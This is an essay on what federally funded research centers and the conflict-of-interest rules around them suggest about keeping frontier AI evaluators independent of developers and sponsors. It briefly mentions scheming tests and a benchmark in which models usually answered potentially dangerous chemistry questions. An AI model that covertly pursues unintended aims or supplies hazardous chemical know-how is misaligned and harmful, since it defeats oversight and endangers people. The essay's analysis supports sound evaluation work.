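# What federally funded research centers reveal about building independent AI evaluators

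## Federal research centers, contract laboratories and today's AI evaluators

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a privately operated organization that does research or gives technical advice for a US government agency under a long-term agreement that restricts what else it may do. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Los Alamos, and the part of the RAND Corporation that works for the Air Force. A center's sponsor is the agency that sets it up, gives it tasks and provides most of its funding.

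Federally funded research centers date from the 1940s. A government that buys radar networks and missiles needs technical opinions about them from someone who neither sells them nor reports to the officer who ordered them. Governments and the public now want similar opinions about frontier AI models, the most capable systems available, and a handful of young organizations outside the developers (the companies that build the models) have begun to provide them. People describe both kinds of work as independent, but at the research centers the word has meant several different things, and some of those kinds of independence lasted better than others.

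### Why the government went outside

At the start of the Second World War, nearly all American scientists worked in universities and companies. The engineer Vannevar Bush ran a civilian office that brought them into the war effort through contracts. Their work led to better radar, the proximity fuze and the atomic bomb, and to wide use of operations research, a new discipline that used mathematics to study how to use weapons and forces well. When the war ended, most of the scientists wanted to go back to their universities, but the armed services wanted to keep some of them.

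According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), a background paper for Congress, Air Force planners thought in October 1945 that civil service pay and personnel rules would keep them from assembling a first-rate group inside the government. They also expected that scientists would be hard to recruit into a project the military ran directly, and that a university would probably not want such secret work.

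So much of the original case was about hiring. Unbiased analysis was among the stated reasons early on, but the idea that a center is more objective when it is separate from industry and free of other restrictions took hold gradually, by about 1960. Over time, the case against using federal staff also came to depend less on pay and more on their position, since an officer or civil servant could find it hard to criticize equipment that their own boss had asked for.

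### What a center gives up and what it gets

A defense center agrees not to make a profit, manufacture products, take commercial clients or compete for federal work. In return, it gets a long relationship with its sponsor, largely free of competition. It also gets access that an ordinary contractor would not have, including to government data, suppliers' proprietary data, and direct contact with government employees and facilities.

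Each agreement runs for at most five years, and the sponsor may renew it after a review for up to five more. Renewal almost always goes to the incumbent without a competition, though the agency has to justify this. The relationships can last for decades. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had operated under the same contract since 1964, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021).

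The two halves of the bargain depend on each other. A missile manufacturer has reason to show outsiders its confidential designs only if they can never compete with it. An organization that has given up other customers needs some assurance that the remaining one will still be a customer next year.

The bargain also reverses the usual federal approach to purchasing, in which the government fixes a minimum quality and buys from the lowest bidder. With research centers, it tries to buy the best work available and controls the cost by capping total spending. In the 1990s, Congress set a yearly ceiling on what the Defense Department could spend at its centers, which was too low to cover all the work program managers wanted.

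These terms are looser in practice. Industrial firms may run centers, as Rockwell, Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Westinghouse did for the Energy Department in 1995, so "nonprofit" describes the defense centers better than the whole class. Some centers charge a fee above cost, which pays for capital and a little research of their own choosing. Some have bid for work from state or foreign governments. The ban on competing applies to the center but not to its parent organization, which can still sell other services to the government.

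For-profit consultants have long complained about the study centers. In the 1940s nobody else could do operations research, but by the 1990s plenty of companies could, and critics called the centers dinosaurs. Defenders answered that a company that depends on winning one contract after another cannot keep a specialized team together through lean years. A sponsor is not supposed to give a center work that others could do as effectively, but the Office of Technology Assessment conceded that officials probably sometimes did so because it was quicker and easier than holding a competition. That seems right, since the sponsor both wants the work done and decides whether anyone else could do it.

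### The written definition

For about twenty years the centers had no common definition. Officials called them "research centers," then from 1961 "Federal Contract Research Centers." In November 1967 the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology renamed them FFRDCs and set criteria for them, although the older name stayed in use for years. A center had to receive at least 70 percent of its funding from one agency, have a relationship of at least five years with that agency, and be government-owned. RAND and several other well-known centers never met the last condition.

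The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the White House office that sets purchasing policy, revised the definition in a policy letter of April 4, 1984. In general, an activity had to meet all of these tests before an agency could call it an FFRDC:

- It performs, analyzes, integrates, supports or manages research or development.
- It works at the government's direct request or under a broad government charter. The government monitors the results directly, but not so closely that it disrupts the work or treats the staff as its own employees.
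- It gets 70 percent or more of its financial support from the government, usually with one agency predominating.
- The government owns most of its facilities or has paid for them under contract.
- A university, a group of universities, another nonprofit or an industrial firm operates it, as an autonomous body or as a separate unit of a parent.
- It has, or expects to have, a long-term relationship with its main sponsor under a specific agreement.

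The 70 percent test required organizations to get most of their income from the government they advised, which may surprise anyone who associates independence with having many funders. The test classified organizations but did not safeguard their judgment. If anything, it guaranteed funding dependence, meaning that an evaluator could not survive losing one funder.

The letter also excluded activities engaged mainly in routine quality control and testing. A laboratory that ran the same certification test on every product would not have qualified, because the category was for work that required research or technical judgment.

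In 1990 a shorter version of the definition went into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, as section 35.017. It added that a center should offer its sponsor "a quick response capability." By contrast, the Air Force had earlier put RAND in California partly to keep officers in Washington from interrupting it with daily requests.

In 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, began rewriting all of it under an executive order, and the provisions on research centers moved from section 35.017 to a new subpart 35.4. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that virtually all agencies have adopted the rewritten texts as interim deviations from the old ones. The Council formally proposed the new part 35 on September 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19, but gave no date for a final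 rule. The wording could still change, since some of the formal proposals go further than the interim texts, according to Wiley's running account, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

Under the interim text, which the Council published in its *FAR Overhaul*, a center exists to meet special long-term research or development needs that existing government or contractor resources cannot meet as effectively. It must "operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence." It must also be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning business ties or roles of the organization itself that could bias its judgment or give it an unfair advantage. It must fully disclose its affairs to the sponsoring agency, but it has no matching duty to the public. The text no longer sets a funding percentage, and it does not define independence.

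Most of the rewrite puts the same rules in plainer English. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 35 Crosswalk* marks the old and new wording against each other. A few edits go a little further. The old section stated that it was "not the Government's intent" for a center to use its privileged access to compete with private companies; the new one uses "must not." The rewrite also drops a sentence that made the sponsor responsible for keeping other agencies' work within the center's purpose.

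### Three types of center

Study and analysis centers are what most people call think tanks. The Center for Naval Analyses descends from a wartime Navy group that had about 80 scientists when the war ended. In November 1945, MIT reluctantly agreed to take over the contract, though it had never seen the staff, who worked 500 miles from its campus. During the Korean War the group worked out how to make air attacks and shore bombardment more effective, and one of its scientists died in combat. In 1962 the Navy merged it with several smaller groups to form the present center. The Smithsonian Institution was going to hold the contract, but the Chief Justice of the United States, who sat on its board, objected. The Franklin Institute took it instead, and the center stayed open as its operator changed to the University of Rochester, then the Hudson Institute, and by 1995 a corporation of its own.

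Systems engineering centers help an agency specify, buy and run complicated systems that companies build. The Aerospace Corporation has done this since 1960 for the Air Force's space programs. Its engineers give the government enough technical knowledge and institutional memory to deal with rocket and satellite contractors on roughly equal terms. Of the three types of center, systems engineering centers come closest to checking a developer's work while it is under way. In the mid-1990s the company pointed to 71 consecutive launches over seven years with no major failure, when commercial launches failed about one time in six. The record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from Aerospace's oversight and how much from the rockets, the budgets and the customer's patience.

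Laboratories do experiments and build prototypes. The Air Force, Navy and Army wanted more experimental work on air defense than RAND was willing and able to do, so they jointly asked MIT to set up Lincoln Laboratory, which opened in 1951. The laboratory developed an air defense network that pioneered using a digital computer to control events as they happened. By 1995 it employed about 2,300 people.

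The think tanks are the best-known part of the system but account for a small part of its budget. In fiscal 1994 the Defense Department spent roughly $1.37 billion at its ten centers, based on adding up the Office of Technology Assessment's figures. The six think tanks, or study and analysis centers, received about $256 million of that. Two systems engineering centers, Aerospace and MITRE, received about $813 million.

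### How many there have been

The government created more than 70 defense centers between the start of the Second World War and 1991. The Office of Technology Assessment's summary puts the peak, 43 at one time, in 1972. This is a slip. The year-by-year table in the same document has 43 defense centers in fiscal 1961 and only 13 in 1972. (The total for all agencies was 66 in both years, which may be how the mistake arose.)

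| Year | All FFRDCs | Defense | Atomic energy, later Energy Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 46 | 27 | 18 |
| 1961 | 66 | 43 | 20 |
| 1969 | 74 | 16 | 20 |
| 1973 | 39 | 11 | 21 |
| 1978 | 35 | 6 | 20 |
| 1984 | 36 | 10 | 20 |
| 1995 | 39 | 10 | 19 |
| 2021 | 42 | 10 | 16 |

The figures up to 1995 come from National Science Foundation lists compiled by the Office of Technology Assessment, which warned of errors and omissions. Those for 2021 come from the Congressional Research Service. The figures measure a label as much as an activity, since organizations become FFRDCs, in the Office's words, "because the federal government says they are." Most of the defense centers that left the list kept operating after the government removed their status, as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins did.

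Of the 42 centers in July 2021, 27 were laboratories, 10 were study and analysis centers and 5 were systems engineering centers. Federal agencies committed $15.4 billion to the whole group in fiscal 2020, about a tenth of all federal spending on research and development.

### Contract laboratories and government laboratories

A contract laboratory does research or testing for whichever client pays, and has no FFRDC status. Many of the best known are nonprofits. SRI, founded as the Stanford Research Institute, supported the Army's experiments with new combat methods at Fort Ord, California, from the 1950s, but it was never a federal research center. Battelle Memorial Institute, in Columbus, Ohio, is harder to classify because it works for companies and agencies on contract, appears on the list of former Air Force centers, and operates the Pacific Northwest laboratory for the Energy Department.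 The exemption for parent organizations allows this mixture because the restrictions apply to only one unit, and the rest of the institute can choose its clients freely.

The two models have opposite weaknesses. A contract laboratory with hundreds of clients can survive losing one, but any of them may be the company whose product it is testing. A federal research center has agreed not to work for such companies, but it has one customer it could hardly survive without.

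In a government laboratory, such as the Naval Research Laboratory, federal employees do the work. Such laboratories are far more common than FFRDCs. The government itself operated 707 of the 779 federal research facilities in a 1978 congressional inventory. Ownership of the buildings doesn't reliably distinguish the two. The Congressional Research Service describes FFRDCs as government-owned and contractor-operated, which was true of 30 of the 35 on the official list in 1982. The exceptions were the five centers whose main product was advice: the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Center for Naval Analyses, Aerospace, MITRE's defense center and RAND's Air Force project.

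### Who evaluates frontier AI in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, and examines how developers assess their models' risks. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco, builds tools for studying how models behave and what goes on inside them. The American and British governments also do their own testing, through CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISSI started as the AI Safety Institute and was for a time called CAISI.

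Taxpayers fund the two government bodies. METR and Transluce rely mainly on donors, and Apollo has combined grants with paid work for developers. Some of the field's money comes from people who work at AI companies, and nearly all the evaluators depend on those companies for access to the models.

Several evaluators belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party AI evaluations. The standard covers the evaluator's independence, its access to the system under test and the transparency of its work.

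None of these organizations is an FFRDC. CAISI and the UK institute are closer to government laboratories, and an evaluator that a developer pays resembles a contract laboratory. The donor-funded nonprofits have no close counterpart among the older institutions, although the Ford Foundation provided initial funding for RAND when RAND became a separate corporation in 1948.

Calling one of these bodies independent may mean that it has no stake in the companies it judges. Aerospace was independent in this sense because it built no rockets. But the Defense Department provided $363 million of Aerospace's $379 million in fiscal 1994, and a center that can criticize a supplier may still be unable to tell its own sponsor something unwelcome. Financial dependence is a separate issue, because staff may know they could not survive without a funder's next grant even if the funder never gives them an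 instruction.

A financially independent evaluator may still not control what it studies or whether its report is published. Even an evaluator that controls both may lack access to the information it needs. Research centers see suppliers' confidential data as part of their arrangement, whereas an AI evaluator generally sees what the developer agrees to show it, and this may be true even of an embedded evaluator working inside the company. Finally, the people doing the evaluation have ties of their own, such as shares, a former employer, a spouse's job or the job they hope to have next.

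## Independence from the companies being judged

Federal research centers have to avoid organizational conflicts of interest, which apply to a firm as a whole. A consultancy has such a conflict if its parent company builds the missile its engineers are reviewing, even if none of those engineers would gain financially from a favorable review. Several of the best-known centers were founded to remove a conflict of this kind.

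### Three forms of conflict

*Aetna Government Health Plans, Inc.; Foundation Health Federal Services, Inc* (1995) set out the usual way of sorting these conflicts into three groups: biased ground rules, impaired objectivity and unequal access to information. It is a decision by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, which also rules on protests by companies that have lost federal contracts. The matching rules are in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest*. The current version dates from March 13, 2026.

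A firm that helps set the terms of a purchase and then competes for it can bias those terms in its own favor. A company hired to define the performance an agency needs from a rocket fuel therefore may not win the contract to develop or produce that fuel. A broader ban applies to a contractor that does the systems engineering for a system without overall responsibility for building it. That contractor may not supply the system or any of its major components, or be a subcontractor or consultant to anyone who does. The ban covers only that system. In one FAR example, the systems engineer for a submarine's powerplant can't sell turbines or propellers for it but can sell navigation equipment for the same submarine.

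A firm has impaired objectivity when its work would require it to evaluate itself or a company it has ties to. Agencies may not hire a contractor to evaluate its own bids or a competitor's "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity." The rule presumably covers competitors because a firm can mark a rival down as easily as it can mark itself up.

Unequal access to information gives a firm an advantage without raising any question of bias. If a company studies lasers for an agency and other firms show it confidential research for that purpose, it has to sign agreements protecting their information, and it can't use what it learned to sell its own lasers.

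The rules cover nonprofits, even those created largely with government money. But officials have considerable discretion in applying them. They are supposed to use common sense, and to avoid, neutralize or mitigate a serious conflict before awarding the contract. An agency head can also waive any rule by finding that applying it would not be in the government's interest.

The FAR Overhaul, the rewrite of the regulation, has kept the structure of these rules. Its version of part 9, *Contractor Qualifications*, has a subpart 9.5 with the same headings. In a January notice in the Federal Register (2025), officials had proposed moving the rules to a new subpart 3.12. The FAR Council left that proposal to a separate rulemaking, according to a summary by the law firm Schwabe, *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*.

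### A wall between sister companies

The 1995 dispute was over a contract worth more than $2.5 billion to manage health care for military retirees and families in California and Hawaii. The military's health program relied on a consulting firm, Lewin-VHI, to judge the costs in the bids. Lewin's parent, Value Health, also owned a mental health company. Less than four weeks before revised bids were due, one bidder, QualMed, began talks with that company about a subcontract that would be worth about $183 million.

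Value Health's lawyer wrote a plan for handling the conflict, under which the two subsidiaries would not communicate about the contract and the evaluators' pay would not depend on the result. The lawyer wrote that the companies shared no officers, although they had the same corporate secretary, and left out that three of the four directors on their boards were the same people. The agency's lawyer approved the plan the day after first reviewing it, without checking any of its claims. During the evaluation, Lewin's staff left one part of the mental health scoring to another consultant but challenged that consultant's scores in meetings, and some of the scores changed. QualMed finished in a near tie with a rival, Foundation, and won the contract.

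GAO upheld the protests although it had no evidence that the evaluators were biased. It considered a wall between subsidiaries "virtually irrelevant" to impaired objectivity, because the wall can stop information from passing but the organization still has an interest in the result. GAO presumes harm once the facts establish a conflict that is more than trivial. It also found that the agency could not reasonably let the company with the conflict decide how to describe and resolve it. GAO recommended that the agency end QualMed's contract and give the work to Foundation, if there was no other obstacle.

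Presuming harm is hard on honest evaluators, but requiring proof of bias seems worse. Lewin was making subjective forecasts of future costs, and an outsider could hardly have proved whether they were biased. GAO still hears such cases. In *A Square Group, LLC* (2024), it sustained a protest because an agency had not reasonably considered the winning bidder's plan for mitigating an impaired objectivity conflict.

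### How the centers left the manufacturers

The Air Force ran into these problems in the 1940s and 1950s, before subpart 9.5 existed. Project RAND began in March 1946 as a $10 million contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. Air Force planners thought the project needed an existing firm to start well. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it also helped that the son of General Hap Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, was married to Donald Douglas's daughter. The project's task was to recommend techniques and equipment for intercontinental warfare, so employees of one aircraft maker were advising the Air Force on what it should seek from all of them.

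Rival manufacturers were suspicious, although some, including Boeing and Northrop, received subcontracts from RAND. Douglas believed that officials, anxious to look fair, had denied it contracts it would otherwise have won. The project moved to separate offices in 1947, but its staff still worked for Douglas. In 1948 they transferred to a new nonprofit with its own board, the RAND Corporation, which signed its contract with the Air Force that November.

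RAND later had to spin off a division that supported training for the air defense system and had grown to twice the size of the rest of the organization. The original proposal was to turn the division into a for-profit company, but the Air Force refused because of possible conflicts of interest. On December 1, 1957, it became a nonprofit, the System Development Corporation.

That same autumn, the Air Force was less careful with a small planning office that estimated whether proposed weapons were technically feasible. The office wanted a central group of analysts and had chosen Corvey Engineering as the contractor. Melpar, which made test equipment and sold it to the Defense Department, then bought Corvey. In September 1957 Melpar won a contract to run the analysis office with Corvey's people, and tried to keep them physically and organizationally separate from the rest of the company. Other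 companies objected, and so did the Air Force's own research and development command.

The Air Force asked RAND to take over the office. RAND thought the work did not fit its mission and suggested using an Air Force analysis group of about 200 people, but officials apparently doubted that group's performance and objectivity. So RAND helped establish Analytic Services, or ANSER, a nonprofit that started in July 1958 with the core of Melpar's team. ANSER became independent of RAND three years later, though two RAND members sat on its board.

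The most important separation involved the country's first long-range missiles. In 1954 the Air Force hired the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation for systems engineering because it wanted an organization that would not manufacture any part of the missiles. The group that did the work, which became Space Technology Laboratories in 1957, had access to government plans and the manufacturers' confidential data. Ramo-Wooldridge's contract kept it out of the hardware business, but its financial backer, Thompson Products, supplied the aircraft industry and had no such restriction. The two companies merged in 1958 to form TRW.

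Committees in both houses of Congress investigated the arrangement. In September 1959 a House subcommittee recommended converting the missile group into a nonprofit like RAND. TRW did not want to give up the group, so the Air Force asked a committee of private citizens to organize a replacement. The Aerospace Corporation was founded on June 3, 1960, with a board but no staff, and within six months it employed more than 1,700 people.

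Corvey and Ramo-Wooldridge were both acceptable advisers when the Air Force hired them. Corvey stopped being acceptable when a manufacturer bought it, and Ramo-Wooldridge when it merged with one. Lewin's troubles also began when Value Health acquired it. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so a manufacturer can't buy it after the work has started. This may be the most useful feature of nonprofit status, since that status doesn't make the staff more fair-minded.

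### What a new owner changed at Aerospace

About 75 percent of Aerospace's staff came from Space Technology Laboratories. Aerospace also bought its first buildings from the Laboratories and paid them under a subcontract to continue the work during the changeover. By the end of 1960, many of the engineers must have been checking the same missiles with the same colleagues as a year earlier.

An engineer at Aerospace who wrote a specification that suited TRW's products no longer brought in business for the engineer's own employer. The Air Force wrote a right of entry for Aerospace into the other manufacturers' contracts, and those manufacturers could now open their plants without showing them to a competitor's subsidiary.

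By GAO's later reasoning this would be enough, because the conflict belongs to the organization and Aerospace was a different one. But the engineers could still defend designs they had helped specify at the old firm. They also had friends at TRW, and some may have kept shares in it or thought of going back. The Air Force could have avoided these ties by recruiting elsewhere, but most people who understood ballistic missiles in 1960 were already working on them, and a staff new to the program would have known much less about it.

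The separation has lasted. GAO's July 2022 report *Defense Research Centers* lists Aerospace as an FFRDC with about $605 million in defense obligations for fiscal 2021 and a contract running to September 2028. This is good evidence that a center can stay out of the industry it watches for sixty years, but weaker evidence about the quality of its judgments, which depends on much else.

### Experts for a nuclear regulator

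The Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed independence from another part of the government. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the Energy Department responsible for building a repository for spent reactor fuel and the Commission responsible for deciding whether to license it. Many of the country's specialists worked for the Energy Department's laboratories and contractors. If the Commission had hired them to check the application, they would have been judging their own client's work.

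In 1987 the Commission established its own FFRDC, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses. It placed the center at Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit contract laboratory in San Antonio, Texas. The Energy Department did not apply for its license until 2008, so the Commission spent two decades building expertise before it had an application to review.

A separate conflict-of-interest law, section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act, covers the Commission's contractors. Congress added it in 1978, and Subpart 9.5 exempts purchases covered by such a law. A prospective contractor must disclose any activity or relationship that might impair its advice. The Commission may normally sign the contract only if it finds that a conflict is unlikely or that conditions in the contract avoid it. If no conditions would be enough, it can still sign if it decides that the contract is in the best interests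 of the United States and adds terms that reduce the conflict.

Putting the center inside a contract laboratory carried some risk, because another of the institute's divisions could have worked for the Energy Department on the repository and recreated the conflict the center existed to avoid. The concern was limited to relations with one applicant on one subject, so the institute did not have to give up all its other work. In a similar example in the FAR, a contractor that helps an industry's regulator process license applications should not advise any of the applicants during that work or for a reasonable period afterward.

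### Scale AI and Goodfire

Scale AI is a company that mainly provides training data for AI. In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, chose it as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale and the institute were to develop the criteria together, and developers could choose whether to share their results with governments. Four months later Meta, which builds frontier models, paid about $14 billion for a 49 percent nonvoting stake in Scale.

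The partnership has since released its first product, DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. The best model answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous.

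All three forms of conflict are possible here. Scale, which Meta partly owns, helped write the test and so helped set the ground rules. It also scored the models, which would impair its objectivity if Meta's were among them. And because Scale sells training data and has access to unpublished questions, its customers could gain from seeing those questions. None of this is evidence that Scale favored Meta or shared any questions.

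Meta's position is also weaker than TRW's was. TRW owned its missile group outright and could have sold hardware based on the group's advice. Meta has no votes at Scale, and Scale earns nothing directly when a Meta model does well. Any pressure probably comes from managers who don't want to embarrass an investor that put in so much money.

The government has kept some control over the work. CAISSI chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that officials have to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. An evaluator using fixed questions also has less discretion than Lewin had in forecasting costs. But having the final say gives officials little control if they don't check the work. The health program's officials had the final say too, and GAO found in 1993 that they adopted Lewin's judgments without meaningful review.

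The conflict-of-interest rules in Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation would not settle the question, because Scale and CAISI work under a cooperative research and development agreement, which federal law does not treat as a procurement contract.

In April 2025, Anthropic took part in a $50 million funding round for Goodfire, which builds tools for examining the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, raised the case in a critique of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, but noted that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

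An investor in Anthropic's position might prefer a harsh report on OpenAI to a kind one, and would have an interest in whatever an assessor saw inside OpenAI. How much this matters depends on the size of the stake and the rights attached to it. In 1992 the military health program let Lewin keep working although a sister company had a share in one bid. That share was about 0.06 percent of the bid price, and GAO later treated it as trivial. If Anthropic still has a small holding with no board seat or special access to information, the conflict may be minor too. Goodfire could answer most of the question by publishing the size of Anthropic's stake and the rights that come with it.

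### AEF-1's control clause

Section 2.2 of AEF-1, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, sets this condition: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the developer whose model is under test, so an evaluator that a competing developer controls can meet the condition, although section 2.4(3) would require it to disclose any equity the competitor holds.

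If Douglas had controlled RAND's work in 1947, a RAND study of a Douglas bomber would have failed the clause, while a study of a Boeing bomber would have passed. That result would have been odd, because Douglas's competitors were the ones suspicious of the arrangement.

The word "exercise" may leave another gap. Ownership is more naturally understood as a form of control, but a literal reading would let a developer own an evaluator, leave it alone during the assessment and still meet the condition. GAO avoids this ambiguity by presuming harm from the relationship itself.

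A better defense for leaving competitors out is that the main worry in AI evaluation is lenient reports, and a competitor has little reason to pay for leniency. A developer that suspects an evaluator of working for a rival can also refuse to let it in, at least while evaluations are voluntary. OpenAI agreed to work with Goodfire more than a year after Anthropic's investment in Goodfire became public. Defenders could add that AEF-1 sets minimum conditions, and that a strict ban might exclude capable organizations from a field with few of them.

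This defense works better for a small investment than for control. Developers are rivals, but they also share some interests, such as avoiding costly safety requirements. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic while Anthropic controlled an evaluator of OpenAI, without either arrangement by itself violating section 2.2. Each company would then have a reason to go easy on the other. An evaluator controlled by a rival could also pass a developer's secrets to that rival, even if its report were fair. For comparable government work, the FAR requires a written agreement to protect other companies' information, and the contracting officer has to obtain a copy.

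Disclosure would help readers judge a competitor's stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms of engagement, which would keep developers from shopping for a favorable auditor. But someone still has to decide when a disclosed tie is too strong, and in 1995 GAO objected to leaving that decision to the company that had the conflict.

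Medicine has a middle course. Bak-Coleman cites rules from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology under which a panelist with a relevant tie to a company may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. A tie counts as relevant if the company makes a competing drug or device.

AEF-1 already asks whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the system provider "or its direct competitors." An evaluator would have to answer yes if one of its staff also worked for Anthropic during an assessment of OpenAI. Adding the same words to section 2.2 would rule out control by a rival but still allow a minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire if the evaluator disclosed it.

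## Independence from the sponsor

When the Air Force moved its analysts out of the aircraft companies, it addressed the manufacturers' conflict of interest but not its own. It had to justify its bombers and missiles to Congress, and it now paid for much of the expert opinion about them.

Some RAND analysts worried about this at the time. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. In interviews, he said that RAND was becoming a captive of its client, the Air Force, and had turned into the "loyal opposition." Air Force officials, however, thought RAND paid them too little attention, and in 1961 they tried to cut its budget in half.

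### What counts as capture

Capture is a lasting bias in an evaluator's judgments toward the interests of a party that has power over it. It can happen without orders from that party. Staff may infer which findings lead to more work, or a sponsor may keep promoting people who already agree with it.

Responsiveness can look like capture from outside. A responsive center answers its sponsor's actual questions on time. If the Air Force has to choose between two missiles by June, a center that drops a favorite long-term project to compare them is doing its job. It is captured if it skews the comparison toward the missile the generals prefer. An honest center will still agree with the generals when they prefer the better missile, so agreement alone doesn't show capture.

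RAND's early quarrel with the Air Force was mostly about responsiveness. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Air Force complained in a 1952 study that RAND avoided real weapons development. RAND would not take part in any analysis that could lead to a contract for an industrial firm, because judging companies' proposals would have compromised the unbiased position it had left Douglas to secure. The complaint was reasonable, because the Air Force needed somebody to do that work, and Aerospace and MITRE later did it regularly.

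An outsider can learn almost nothing from a single favorable report about whether the sponsor has captured the center. Counting favorable reports is only a little better, because the sponsor picks the questions and may ask mainly about programs it expects to do well. It is more useful to check whether a group with the same data and no tie to the sponsor reached a different conclusion, or whether the center's findings changed after a threat although the evidence had not. Comparing drafts can show where a criticism disappeared. Forecasts also help once enough time has passed to check them, because a captured center's errors will mostly favor its sponsor instead of going in both directions, as an honest center's would.

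Much of this evidence stays secret in defense work. The evidence that becomes public is usually of pressure, such as a canceled contract or a dismissed director. It doesn't show whether the analysts gave in, and analysts can also change their findings to please a sponsor that hasn't pressured them.

### Closing an office to remove its director

The Army set up the Operations Research Office in 1948 under a contract with Johns Hopkins University. It chose a university partly to give the staff intellectual independence, although the office was never on the campus. The staff worked at Fort McNair in Washington and then in Chevy Chase, Maryland, and the Army assigned the office a senior military adviser, usually a colonel.

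The two sides disagreed from the start about what the office was for. Many of the researchers thought they should study every aspect of warfare and its long-range implications, while the Army mainly wanted help with logistics and supply. But the office could be very responsive in wartime. Its director, Ellis Johnson, led a team of four into the battle area in Korea, and within a few months there were eight teams with 40 analysts. They tried to examine every destroyed enemy tank on the ground to find out what had hit it. They also persuaded the Air Force to use B-29 bombers at night against tactical targets.

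By 1961 the Army wanted Johnson removed, but Johns Hopkins refused, and the two agreed to end the contract. The Army then created the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC) and on September 1 gave it the old office's research program, staff, equipment and leases. Everyone who moved kept the same salary and conditions. A senior member of the old staff joked that RAC stood for "Relax and Cooperate." The Office of Technology Assessment states that the purpose of the change was to be able to fire Johnson.

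The university gave Johnson some protection because the Army could not simply order his dismissal. The Army had to close one organization and open another to remove him, which made its purpose hard to hide. But the protection lasted only as long as the contract. The analysts who moved to the new corporation lost no pay, but they had seen the Army remove a director it disliked.

This is strong evidence of pressure but weak evidence of capture. Some people resigned, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that the organization could still do its work. The Office did not compare reports from before and after the change, or identify a particular finding that turned the Army against Johnson. He might have ended up in that position because he was a difficult manager or because he was an honest critic.

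Even if the staff did relax and cooperate, the Army said in the early 1970s that it would no longer support the corporation as a federal research center, and offered to take some of the staff into the government. The corporation sold itself to a private company instead, and the Army built its own analysis agency. The Office of Technology Assessment inferred that the Army no longer cared whether its advisers were independent. The Army's choice has some logic, because a sponsor that wants agreement can get it from its own employees without supporting a separate corporation.

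### Changing who runs the center

The Navy twice replaced the institution that ran the Center for Naval Analyses. In 1967 it complained that studies done under the Franklin Institute were late, poor in quality and unrealistic, and it disliked some of the Institute's management changes. It considered RAND and SRI before settling on the University of Rochester.

The 1967 change looks like an attempt to get better service, although "unrealistic" might have been a polite word for "unwelcome." The new contract provided for wider distribution of the center's studies and gave its director a more visible place in the Navy's councils. Rochester also insisted on money for research that the center would choose for itself. A sponsor that wanted a quieter adviser probably wouldn't have agreed to these terms.

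The second change is harder to interpret. In May 1983 the Navy told Rochester that it was opening the contract to competition. Several institutions competed, and the Hudson Institute took over on October 1. Sponsors nearly always renew with the incumbent, so the Navy may have had a special reason. One possibility is that John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, was campaigning for a 600-ship fleet, and skeptical studies from the Navy's own center could have embarrassed him.

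That suggests a motive for Lehman but does not establish one. The Office of Technology Assessment records the competition and its result but gives no reason for it. Rochester had held the contract for sixteen years, and companies had been complaining for decades about work that centers received without competing. The charge of retaliation would be supported by a memo connecting the decision to a particular study, a demand that Rochester dismiss someone, like the Army's demand to Johns Hopkins, or a shift in the center's conclusions about the fleet after Hudson arrived. Without such evidence, the 1983 competition shows only that the Navy could replace a center's operator in about five months.

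The Navy also had a more direct form of control. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986) covered nine defense centers and found that only the Navy had a veto over appointments, which let it block the choice of the center's president and vice president. If the Army had held a similar power in 1948, it might have kept Johnson from becoming director.

### Leon Gouré and the Viet Cong

In 1964 the Pentagon asked RAND to find out what kept the Viet Cong fighting. For the resulting Viet Cong Motivation and Morale study, interviewers questioned prisoners and defectors in South Vietnam. Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, who led the first phase, described a disciplined and committed enemy. Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on Soviet civil defense, then took over. Officials who were expanding the bombing welcomed his report that air and artillery attacks were wearing down the Viet Cong's morale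 and that villagers often blamed the guerrillas for drawing the attacks.

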